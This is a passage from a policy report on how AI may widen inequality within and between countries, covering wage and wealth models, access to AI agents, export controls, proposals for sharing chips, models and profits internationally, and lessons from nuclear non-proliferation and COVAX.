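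These programmes are therefore more vulnerable to cuts in health, education and aid budgets than to a shortage of advanced chips.

### Who pays

Companies and foundations support much of the early work. OpenAI staff helped run the first Penda study, and the Mastercard Foundation supported the study in Edo. Google's charitable arm and the Gates Foundation backed the Sierra Leone trial, according to The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026). The Gates Foundation and the United Arab Emirates fund the organisation that helped pay for India's monsoon forecasts. Google also provides free flood forecasts for 80 countries, many of which could not produce their own.

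Governments have been essential to the largest programmes. India's agriculture ministry sent the monsoon forecasts through its own text-message system and planned to move the work to Indian agencies for 2026. The state of Odisha took full control of its phone service for farmers in 2022, when it had about 3 million users, and has since expanded it to more than 7 million. Poorer governments that depend on aid will find it harder to take over a successful pilot, especially while aid is shrinking.

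Outside money also affects which tools get tested, and technology companies have an interest in paying for trials of their own chatbots. The World Bank says that philanthropists and technology companies are investing heavily in language models for frontline health care, a use it considers "not yet a priority" because the evidence is mixed. AI screening for tuberculosis and eye disease has better evidence, but health ministries still have to find the money for the machines.

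## How gaps could widen inside countries

AI can widen gaps inside countries if income moves from wages to the owners of AI, or if most of the gains from using it go to cities and formal firms (those that register and pay taxes). Both would probably happen even without rivalry between blocs. Rivalry contributes more directly when governments and companies reserve the best systems for approved users, or when military spending takes money from the public services that poorer people rely on.

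Changes inside rich countries count for more in the Theil index, and most of the states that restrict access to AI are rich.

### Wages and wealth in the United States and its allies

Earlier automation mostly replaced low-paid routine work. AI can do much of the work of well-paid office staff, so it could narrow wage gaps while making the owners of capital richer. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) examines this with a model based on British household data. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income are in occupations where AI can do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. The best-paid workers also own the most wealth and keep more of it in shares, so they benefit if AI raises profits.

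In the model, the wage in each occupation is

wage = labour's share of the work × (value of the occupation's output / number of workers)

Suppose AI raises the value of every occupation's output by 10%, and labour's share of the work in accountancy falls from 60% to 50%. Accountants then earn about 92% of what they earned before (1.1 × 50/60). Cleaners, whose share of the work doesn't change, earn 10% more.

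Rockall and colleagues assume that AI moves as much income from workers to owners between 2014 and 2048 as automation did between 1980 and 2014. They also test one version in which AI makes well-paid workers more valuable and another in which firms decide how much AI to use. The table shows the results for Britain on the Gini index, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 100 (one person has everything).

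| | Past automation | AI, basic version | AI makes well-paid workers more valuable | Firms decide how much AI to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage Gini, points | +2.05 | −1.73 | −0.22 | −3.91 |
| Wealth Gini, points | +6.89 | +7.18 | +7.16 | +13.67 |
| Owners' share of income, percentage points | +5.5 | +5.5 | +5.5 | +10.2 |
| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |
| Average wages | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | −0.5% |

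Wealth inequality rises in every scenario, even when wage gaps narrow. Firms that can choose how much AI to use adopt much more of it, because replacing expensive workers saves the most money. Almost all of the extra output goes to owners.

In this model, nobody changes occupation or becomes unemployed, and AI creates no new kinds of work, so actual wages could change quite differently. The model also has AI's profits staying inside the country, which is more realistic for the United States than for Britain, where much of the money would go to foreign owners.

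Rivalry between blocs could make governments less willing to correct this shift towards owners, though the shift can happen without it. Rockall and colleagues estimate that a 15% tax on capital would lower the wealth Gini by 3.7 points but cut output by 26.9% and average wages by 11.8%, partly because firms would use less AI. The output loss is larger than AI's entire contribution in the same model, so the exact figure deserves some scepticism. Still, a government that believes it is in a race will be especially reluctant to pass a tax that slows AI adoption.

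### Whether AI helps less skilled workers most

AI could also narrow wage gaps by raising pay at the bottom. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) describes a process called simplification, in which AI reduces the skill a task requires. Less skilled people can then compete for jobs that used to be closed to them. For example, a clerk with a good AI assistant might draft contracts that once needed a lawyer.

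One model of the American labour market uses a survey that has followed the same people through their careers, along with language models' ratings of how AI will change each task. In its moderate scenario, the ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to wages at the 10th falls by 24%, and average wages rise by 28%.

Althoff and Reichardt get these results by assuming that everyone adopts AI, but less skilled workers have been slower to do so. When they include adoption costs, the wage ratio still falls by 15%, but average wages rise by only 0.3%. In their model, simplification also gives people less reason to learn, so average skill levels fall, which reduces growth, and verbal skills lose the most value.

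Althoff and Reichardt model wages rather than wealth, so their results are compatible with those of Rockall and colleagues. A country could have smaller pay gaps and much larger fortunes at the top.

Workplace evidence supports the idea that AI helps less skilled workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant let customer-support staff solve 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among the less experienced. But Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, doubt that such results will carry over to AI agents. Staff in such studies used AI as a tool, whereas an agent may do the whole job with little human help.

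Less experienced workers can't benefit from AI at work if they aren't hired. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) describes a Stanford analysis of US payrolls up to June 2026. Employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations lagged behind that of their peers in other occupations, mostly because of weaker hiring. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the difference.

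### Who gets the best agents

Sharp and colleagues divide unequal access to AI agents into availability, quality and quantity. Availability covers whether people can get an agent at all, including whether they can afford one and know how to use it. Quality includes how well the agent reasons, how reliable it is, and which databases and software it can use. Quantity is the number of agents someone can run at once. A thousand agents are closer to a workforce than a tool, although each additional agent helps less if they all work the same way.

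Agents may also compete against each other. An insurer could have its agents challenge every claim, and a customer with a basic free agent might lose arguments that a better one would win. But if good agents were cheap, that customer could be better off than today, when disputing a claim takes hours of filling in forms. Sharp and colleagues expect most people to have basic agents, but expect large gaps to remain in the most valuable uses.

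Ordinary pricing is enough to produce those gaps, since companies charge more for better models and for running many agents. Rivalry between blocs also leads governments to choose who gets access. For example, when the United States relaxed its June 2026 order against Anthropic, selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 four days before the public regained access to Fable 5.

Some screening of users would exist even without rivalry between blocs, to prevent criminal misuse. Under Anthropic's checks for Mythos 5.2, a large bank with a security team is more likely to qualify than a small firm, even if both are honest. The effect on incomes is probably small while public models are nearly as good as restricted ones. It would be much larger if only approved organisations could use AGI.

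### Scarce computing power in restricted countries

Export controls on chips limit how many agents a country can run more than how good those agents are, since a blocked country can still develop or download good models. Suppose a country has enough chips to run a million agents, and the government and its favoured firms use 400,000 of them. If controls halve the supply and these users keep all 400,000, everyone else goes from 600,000 agents to 100,000, a loss of 83% compared with 50% for the country as a whole.

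China has some of the conditions that could widen inequality inside a country, including scarce chips and DeepSeek's recent price rise. Higher prices affect small businesses more than large technology companies with their own data centres. Shareholders in Chinese chipmakers may gain from the lack of American competition.

China's open-weight models work against widening gaps, since a small company can download the same model as a large one. It is unclear whether this effect outweighs the pressures that widen gaps. The best international data on who gains from AI use come from Anthropic, which does not operate in China.

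### Gains for a small professional group in third countries

*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper by Fan and Nguyen (2026), estimates who saves time with AI, using five samples of about a million conversations each with Anthropic's Claude from January 2025 to February 2026. Fan and Nguyen match the conversations to work tasks, estimate the hours saved, and value those hours at local wages. In February 2026 the savings were worth 4.2% of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income ones. The value of time saved is not the same as extra output, and it may go to employers rather than workers.

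Fan and Nguyen use an index from −1 to 1 to measure how the savings are distributed inside each country. Positive values mean the savings go mainly to higher-paid occupations. The index is 0.49 in the United States, 0.78 in Kenya, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania.

These differences partly reflect how few professionals poorer countries have. If a single occupational group received all the savings, the index would equal 2R − 1, where R is the group's position in the country's wage ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. American professionals are 23% of workers, and their R is about 0.77. If they received all the savings, the American index would be 0.53, only slightly above the actual figure, because they already receive 84%. In Tanzania, professionals are less than 5% of workers, so their R and the index are both close to 1. AI use is concentrated among professionals in both countries,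 but in Tanzania this leaves out almost all workers.

AI appears to be spreading to other occupations. The index fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 over the next three months. It fell faster where English is an official language, perhaps because models have more information about those countries' laws, schools and businesses. But the difference was only about 0.005 every three months, tiny compared with the gap between Tanzania and the United States.

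The data have other weaknesses. They cover conversations on Claude's website but not AI that companies build into their own software. Claude itself estimated how much time each task saved. Anthropic also leaves rare tasks out of each country's data to protect privacy, which may make AI use look narrower than it is in countries with small samples.

If AGI benefits mainly professionals, the gains will usually go to people in cities. Few rural people in low-income countries have fast mobile internet, and a street trader or subsistence farmer has fewer uses for a chatbot than an accountant at a registered company. These differences don't depend on rivalry between blocs.

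Export restrictions could increase the advantage of large formal firms. A big Malaysian bank can pay lawyers to apply for a US chip licence, while a start-up may have to rent whatever a foreign cloud company offers. Sharp and colleagues suggest that governments could allow only weaker "export versions" of agents to be sold abroad. A multinational with an American office might then have access to better agents than its local competitors.

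### Call centres as a route into office work

The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of existing jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. Together with the Bank's estimates of how many jobs AI could make more productive, these figures imply that about 3.6 jobs could benefit for each one at risk in developing countries, but only 1.3 in rich countries.

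However, the threatened jobs are often unusually good ones. In lower-income countries, the jobs most exposed to automation are disproportionately entry-level office jobs, which have given women and young people a way into stable work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) cites an International Labour Organization working paper on this point.

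Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, finds that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters. Before that, it had not fallen year on year in any quarter since at least 2009. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in line with other office work, but since the launch of ChatGPT it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing. This comparison makes a general economic slowdown a less likely explanation, though it doesn't prove that AI is responsible.

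In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of call-centre workers who change jobs move up to technical support, software or similar roles, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

The Philippines has done better so far. Its contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times. This growth could fit with a worldwide decline if companies are moving work from rich countries to cheaper ones. AI may even help them do so. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that labour becomes easier to trade across borders when AI helps overcome language differences. Still, the industry has cut its best-case target for 2028 employment across all outsourced services from 2.5 million to 2.14 million.

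The policies that worry the Philippines most are American proposals to bring call-centre work home, including the Keep Call Centers in America Bill. The Philippines is an American ally, so this threat has little to do with rivalry between the blocs. The Straits Times notes that clients may postpone expansion there even before any new rules take effect.

### Military budgets and the distribution of income

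The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warns that higher military spending risks crowding out social spending. Those cuts would hurt poorer households most. Suppose a poor household earns $2,000 a year and a rich one $50,000, and each uses public health care and schooling worth $1,000. A 10% cut in those services would take away 3.3% of the poor household's combined income and services, but only 0.2% of the rich household's. Ordinary income statistics would show no change, because they don't count free services.

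This could happen in all three groups of countries. It has already begun in Russia, a restricted rival. Restricting states can more easily borrow instead. Many third countries can't borrow as easily, but their military spending often responds to local threats rather than to competition between the United States and China.

Military spending can also directly reduce inequality by giving less skilled people jobs in the army or factories, or increase it if most of the money goes to engineers and shareholders. Researchers disagree about which effect is stronger, and some find no effect on inequality.

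*Military Spending and Growth* (2025) finds that military spending increases income inequality and slows growth, partly because of that inequality. The paper uses data from 150 countries between 1960 and 2019. Wars complicate the comparison because they can raise both military spending and inequality.

*Who benefits from increases in military spending?* (Beirne, Mumtaz and colleagues, 2025) studies advanced and emerging economies and finds that output and productivity rise persistently after news about military spending. If this is right, rearmament could bring in some of the tax revenue needed to protect public services, but governments would have to choose to spend it on them.

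Spending on military AI is less likely than traditional military spending to narrow income gaps. Recruiting soldiers or building ships creates work for many people without degrees, while developing autonomous weapons mostly employs a small number of highly paid engineers.

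## Sharing chips, models and access across borders

Countries and companies that lead in AI could share it deliberately instead of leaving its spread to the market. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a paper for the British research organisation GovAI, distinguishes three things they could share: the resources for developing AI (computing power, data, expertise and training methods), access to finished models, and money. Recipients can spend money on anything, but only resources and access can directly make up for restrictions on AI.

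A country's needs depend on its aims. A health ministry that wants advice for its clinics needs access to a good model, while a government that wants to stop relying on foreign suppliers needs chips and engineers, even if its own systems are worse at first. Leading states may have other aims, such as winning customers and allies.

### Computing power

Several governments can jointly pay for a computing centre and let researchers in poorer countries use it remotely. Dennis and colleagues compare this to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. The EU already buys and shares supercomputers through its EuroHPC programme. With time on such machines, a university in Addis Ababa could adapt an open model to Amharic, train a small model or run a public service. Renting 1,000 Nvidia B300 chips at late 2026 prices would cost about $63 million a year, and those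 chips could run 125 copies of a very large open model such as Kimi K3.

A donor can also pay for time on commercial clouds, which is easier to adjust as needs change. India does this for its own developers. Its government said in late 2025 that its subsidised pool had about 38,000 AI chips, which users could rent for about 65 rupees (less than $1) an hour.

The main security risk is that someone uses the chips to train a dangerous model. If the chips stay in the supplier's data centre, the operator can check what kind of work each customer is doing and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. A buyer who takes delivery of the chips can resell them or use them for something else. Engineers may one day build usage limits into the chips, but Dennis and colleagues think this still needs a lot of research.

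While AI chips are scarce, every chip in a shared pool is one that a leading developer can't use, which could slow progress that would eventually help the recipients too.

### Access to finished models

Paying for people to use an existing model usually costs much less than giving them the means to build one. Penda Health's AI tool in Nairobi costs $0.04 per patient, so $10 million would cover 250 million visits. Governments have spent very little on this. The US Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, approved just under $8 million for AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

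Companies could also charge less in poorer countries, though customers in rich countries can disguise their location to get the lower price. In January 2025, feeding a million tokens (word fragments) into Claude 3.5 Sonnet and getting a million back cost $18, which was about 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Dennis and colleagues noted at the time that no leading developer varied its prices by local income. OpenAI has since introduced a cheaper subscription, starting in India in August 2025.

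When a model stays on the supplier's servers, the supplier can monitor its use, block dangerous requests and limit how far customers modify it. The supplier can also offer an older model or a narrow one, such as a model that only identifies crop diseases. These safeguards may not work equally well everywhere. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarizes a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that people can get around safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data.

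When a developer releases a model's weights, recipients can change the model and keep it for good without paying for its training. But the developer can't monitor how people use it or recall it if it proves dangerous. Open release therefore suits models for most civilian uses better than models that could help someone design a biological weapon.

### Training, data and joint laboratories

Training people is cheap and carries little security risk, although the same skills can serve military projects. The bigger problem is emigration. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. A scholarship may therefore benefit a company in California unless the recipient can find a decent research job at home.

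Data can be even cheaper to share. Aya, a project of the Canadian company Cohere, collected text in dozens of languages that most AI models handle badly and published it for anyone to use. A data set of Hausa conversations is very useful to a Nigerian developer but would hardly help a weapons programme.

In a joint laboratory, scientists from several countries would develop AI together, with richer members supplying most of the money and computing power. Poorer members would gain experience and a say in what the laboratory works on. They would also learn how to train advanced models, which a leading state might want to keep secret. A laboratory for crop or disease research would raise fewer objections than one working on AGI.

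*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, counts 49 proposals for new international AI bodies, some of them for joint research or for distributing benefits. It also warns that governments increasingly prefer to adapt existing institutions, and that the United States has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements. Those conditions would make it hard to set up a laboratory that needs secure funding for decades.

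### The United Nations and Africa

The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an AI Governance for Humanity Lab (UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*). They offer advice and a place to negotiate, but do not have large amounts of computing power to give away. According to the panel's November 2026 brief on capacity, a country can benefit from AI without building frontier models, but access alone does not guarantee a benefit. The brief recommends testing systems with questions that native speakers helped write.

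In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI that would depend on voluntary contributions, with a target of $3 billion. That would be enough to rent about 48,000 B300 chips for a year or pay for a lot of training.

The UN Development Programme is also working with DFINITY, a Swiss foundation, on software that would make governments less reliant on American and Chinese AI, according to Sputnik International's *UN to Launch Program to Reduce Countries' Reliance on US AI Technologies* (2026). Sputnik is Russian state media, but its article relays a report by Axios.

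The African Development Bank and UNDP launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026. Officials from the two organisations met in October to move it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). UNDP cites a projection that AI could add up to $1 trillion to African output. The initiative will start in five countries, but its sponsors are still trying to raise the money (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*).

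Most of the new computing power in Africa is commercial. Cassava Technologies, a pan-African company, announced in March 2025 that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and another 12,000 in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria over three to four years. Microsoft and G42 have announced a $1 billion package for Kenya that includes a laboratory in Nairobi for local developers. These projects bring chips closer to African users, who still have to pay to use them.

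### American and Chinese offers

The United States mainly offers to sell its AI technology to other countries. Under its export programme, the government asked groups of companies to propose packages of hardware, data, models, security and applications, and received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). It chose the first 33 in November. American diplomats will present these to foreign governments as a "menu", and the chosen companies get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, as Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with single deals.

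A sale can still widen access if the buyer could not have got the technology otherwise. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could approve "deals industry would pursue anyway". A Japanese bank, for example, can buy American software without diplomatic help. The programme should be judged by whether its federal financing brings in countries such as Zambia or Nepal, which companies might otherwise ignore.

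The largest recent offer went to Qatar, a very rich country. The US government agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). That is about one for every ten residents. Two-thirds are for data centres that American companies run, and the rest are for Qatar's national AI company. The deal includes checks on customers and on physical and remote access.

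China emphasises training and cooperation. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If about 130 developing countries shared them equally, each would get about eight a year. Guterres attended the launch and said that every nation "needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

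China has since ratified WAICO's founding agreement, and its Foreign Ministry now counts 38 founding members (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*). The ministry says the next steps are to get the organisation running and build capacity in the Global South. So far, China's open-weight models have contributed far more to poorer countries than WAICO has.

| Offer | Amount announced | Status in early December 2026 |
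|---|---|---|
| British, Canadian, American and Gates Foundation programme for AI in Africa | £80 million | Sponsors committed this in 2023 |
| UN Global Fund on AI | $3 billion | A target, dependent on voluntary contributions |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | $10 billion | Sponsors still raising the money |
| Chinese training places | 5,000 over five years | A pledge by President Xi |
| American export packages | 33 packages | Help with licences and financing; buyers pay |
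| US–Qatar deal | Up to 300,000 chips | Permission to export; buyers pay |

Only one entry in this table is a firm commitment to give money, and it is the smallest sum. The Qatar deal involves "tens of billions of dollars" of chips, but that money will go to American chip companies.

### Why a leading country might share

Leading countries have selfish reasons to share AI. A pathogen designed with AI in one country can kill people in all of them, so a safety agreement works better if more countries join. But each government is tempted to let the others accept the restrictions. Dennis and colleagues suggest that leading countries could reserve some benefits for countries that join such an agreement and comply with it.

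The offer works only if a country that cheats has enough to lose. Leaving aside any other penalty, a member will keep its promise if

chance of detection × yearly benefit × years of benefit lost > gain from cheating

Suppose membership is worth $1 billion a year to a country, cheating would bring it $3 billion, and it would lose ten years of benefits if caught. To deter cheating, inspectors then need at least a 30% chance of catching it. If half of the benefits, such as training or open models, can't be withdrawn, the country would lose only $5 billion and inspectors would need a 60% chance.

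An unreliable supplier weakens the agreement in the same way. If the member expects a 20% chance each year of permanently losing its benefits even if it complies, it can expect only about 3.6 years' worth of benefits over ten years. Inspectors would then need an 84% chance of detecting a breach to deter it. A government that cuts off its partners for unrelated reasons therefore makes its own safety agreements harder to enforce.

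Sharing could also make a race more or less likely, depending on what the leader shares. Suppose that winning an AI race is worth $100 billion, taking part costs $10 billion, and a lagging state has a 5% chance of winning. Its expected winnings are $5 billion, less than the cost of taking part, so it stays out. If shared technology raises its chance to 15%, its expected winnings rise to $15 billion and it joins. But if the leader also gives $6 billion in benefits to each state that stays out, the lagging state does better by staying out, because racing would bring a net gain of only $5 billion. Dennis and colleagues cite modelling work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe that also finds that sharing technology can make a race more likely when it narrows the gap.

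Some things are safe to share even with a rival. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit so that satellites don't collide, since debris from a crash would threaten American satellites too. AI tools for spotting epidemics or repairing widely used software could also be safe to share, although attackers can learn from a software repair where the weakness was.

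### Whether sharing creates dependence

The strategic argument is strongest when the leader can take the benefits away, which is also what worries its critics. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that if the United States or China shares AI on its own terms, it will probably strengthen its own position more than the recipient's. Recipients would get useful tools but little control over them, and would feel more pressure to choose a side.

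Dennis and colleagues point to earlier failures to share benefits between countries. Poorer countries have supplied genetic samples of diseases for research, but usually haven't received a fair share of the resulting vaccines and drugs. The UN declared that space exploration should benefit all humankind, but most countries still depend on a few space powers. Dennis and colleagues add that a recipient could end up worse off if it builds its public services around a promise that the leader later breaks.

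Wiaterek and Snoeij want poorer countries to find their own sources of bargaining power. India is their main example because AI companies badly want access to its huge market, so it could demand chips and local development as well as subscriptions. Regional alliances might help smaller countries do the same. Their proposal is more a research agenda than a plan, and it is unclear what a small, poor country such as Malawi could withhold to gain bargaining power.

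Rivalry between the blocs gives some countries leverage, since a government with offers from both can ask for better terms. But this works only while both blocs tolerate this bargaining.

Dependence is also a matter of degree. A country that refuses foreign AI and has none of its own gains no useful independence. It could instead accept foreign models but require several months' notice before a cut-off, keep its data in a form that other systems can read, and test an open model as a backup. Penda's ability to switch models is a small example. These precautions cost far less than building a national frontier model, but they require some trained staff.

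### The fairness argument

Sharing might also be a duty, whether or not it helps the leaders. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone, including people who had no part in making advanced technology, has a claim to benefit materially from it, and that a mere chance to benefit is not enough. They begin with the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in seventeenth-century London who invented obstetric forceps and kept them secret for over three generations while women and babies died in difficult births. Volvo, by contrast, let any carmaker use its three-point seat belt for free.

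Advocates of sharing AGI's benefits across borders give five arguments. First, some technologies are needed to meet basic human rights, and the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to share in the benefits of science. Second, technology that could do enormous good should not go to waste. Third, nobody chooses which country to be born in. Fourth, inventors build on knowledge that people all over the world have added to over centuries. Fifth, the global economy has unjust rules that helped some countries get ahead.

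The human rights argument is strong for medicines but weaker for AI because, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept, people in most cases don't yet need AI to secure their rights. The argument also seems to stop applying once basic needs are met, and it does not settle whether companies or governments have to act. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore rely on all five arguments together.

If the fairness argument is right, a government can't defend a plan to share AI only with its allies, because everyone has a claim to the benefits. That claim doesn't extend to the technology itself, so a government could keep a dangerous model secret and still meet its duty by giving away the vaccines that the model helped to design. This makes the argument easier to reconcile with security than it first appears, though it demands much more than any current offer provides.

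A sceptic can reply that companies would invest less if they expected to give much of the benefit away, which could leave poorer countries with less in the end. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge the need to reward innovation and leave the design of a system to later work.

### What the United States and China have discussed

The two leading AI powers have started to talk about AI safety rather than sharing. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has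 a new front*.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

None of these reported agreements involved the two governments sharing chips, models or money with each other or with third countries. In the same month, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. The incident channel is at least a modest way to share information, like the satellite data. It could also help third countries if the two governments passed on warnings about dangerous flaws.

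Dennis and colleagues expect sharing with a competitor to be much harder than sharing with a partner. They suggest the United States might consider it if it had an overwhelming lead and wanted to reassure others that they would still be safe and prosperous. China would have little reason to trust such a promise, since a country that far ahead could break it with few consequences.

### Nuclear technology in exchange for inspections

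Supporters of a bargain over AI often cite nuclear technology as a precedent. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to help them develop it and to negotiate disarmament.

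The promise not to build nuclear weapons has held well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The benefits were much smaller than many had hoped. Only about 30 countries generate nuclear power, and Africa's only operating nuclear power station is in South Africa. The IAEA does help around 150 countries in other ways, including with radiotherapy for cancer and better crop varieties. Disarmament fell furthest short of those hopes, since the nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads.

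Civilian benefits were probably not the main reason the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty held. Many countries never wanted a bomb, and others relied on American or Soviet protection. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programmes under American pressure. An AI agreement that offered chips and cloud credits but no security guarantees would lack much of what made the treaty work.

Sharing nuclear technology also helped some countries get closer to building a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced a security threat. Some of these countries may have sought the help because they already wanted weapons, so the true effect of the help could be smaller.

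A bargain over AI would be easier to enforce if it covered computing power and supervised access rather than model weights. Anyone who steals a model can copy it in minutes, so weights would be harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can weigh and seal in a store. Like reactors, large clusters of chips are easier to monitor. The clusters are expensive, use a lot of electricity and depend on a few suppliers.

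### How COVAX fell short

COVAX shows what can happen when poorer countries depend on a technology that everyone wants at once. Gavi (an alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries), the World Health Organization and the research coalition CEPI set it up in 2020 to buy Covid-19 vaccines for the whole world. Rich countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer economies. The organisers aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for about 20% of people in each participating country.

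The first shipment from COVAX, the global Covid-19 vaccine-sharing programme, reached Ghana in February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating. The shortage lasted most of the year, and COVAX had delivered about 900 million doses by the end of it. When the programme closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 economies. Gavi estimates that it prevented 2.7 million deaths in the poorer economies.

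Rich countries caused much of the delay by signing their own contracts before COVAX had enough money to compete. COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in early 2021, the government kept the vaccines for its own people and exports nearly stopped for months. Donated doses later filled part of the gap, but many arrived at short notice and close to their expiry dates, which made it hard for health ministries to plan.

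Governments did not have to be malicious to put their own voters first during the COVID-19 pandemic, and COVAX, the global vaccine-sharing program, had no means of stopping them. The same could happen with AGI. If computing power suddenly became worth ten times as much, American and Chinese companies would have strong reasons to use their chips themselves, and their governments might order them to.

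A sharing scheme for AI would therefore need to secure its supply before a boom begins. It could buy chips or long contracts while they are affordable, and spread them across several countries so that no single government could cut off everyone. AI is easier to deliver than vaccines because a supplier can serve another user in Ghana in seconds, without cold storage or a cargo plane. But a vaccinated person stays protected after the supplier stops exporting, while a clinic that uses a remote model loses it as soon as someone cuts off access.

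## Sharing the money and the ownership

Sharing AI income across borders means collecting part of what companies in a few countries earn and paying it to people who can't vote in those countries. The main proposals differ in how they would do this.

| Proposal | What it draws on | Who collects | Who receives | If Washington or Beijing refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A company's extreme profits | A trust named in the contract | People anywhere | Companies can still sign, but their government could tax the profits first or block some payments |
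| International tax agreement | Multinationals' profits | National tax authorities | Governments of countries with customers | The agreement misses most AI profits |
| Token tax | Spending on AI | The government where the user lives | The same government | Others can go ahead but risk tariffs |
| Public fund | Shares in AI companies | The fund's managers | Usually the fund's own citizens | Others can buy listed shares unless the companies' home state stops them |
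| Global dividend | Any of these sources | An international fund | Individuals, starting with the poorest | The fund starts smaller |

### What a payment would be worth

If AI companies together made $1 trillion a year in profit and contributed 20% of it, that would raise $200 billion, slightly more than rich donors gave in aid in 2025. The table compares the resulting payments with average output per person, which is about $1,270 a year in Ethiopia and $85,000 in the United States.

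| Who shares the $200 billion | Payment per person | Share of Ethiopian average | Share of American average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world (8.3 billion) | $24 | 1.9% | 0.03% |
| People in extreme poverty (811 million) | $247 | 19% | 0.3% |
| Americans only (340 million) | $588 | 46% | 0.7% |

A payment of $24 is worth about a week's work to an average Ethiopian and half an hour's work to an average American. Paying it to everyone would lower the ratio of average American to average Ethiopian income only from about 67 to 66. Dividing the same total among only the poorest people would do far more good per dollar, because someone living on $3 a day would gain almost a quarter of a year's income.

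AI owners would have to contribute much more to stop AI from widening the gap. In the model of AI ownership, the South has four-fifths of the world's people and a sixth of the North's income per person. The South needs about 40% of AI rents to keep the income ratio from widening. If it owned 20% of them, owners would have to contribute a third of all rents to a fund that paid everyone equally.

### A pledge made in advance

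*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. Companies would sign before they had a serious prospect of such profits. The rate rises with a company's profit as a share of world output, much like an income tax. The dollar figures below are based on current world output of about $115 trillion.

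| Part of the company's profit | In dollars today | Share owed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | Up to $115 billion | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | $115 billion to $1.15 trillion | 1% |
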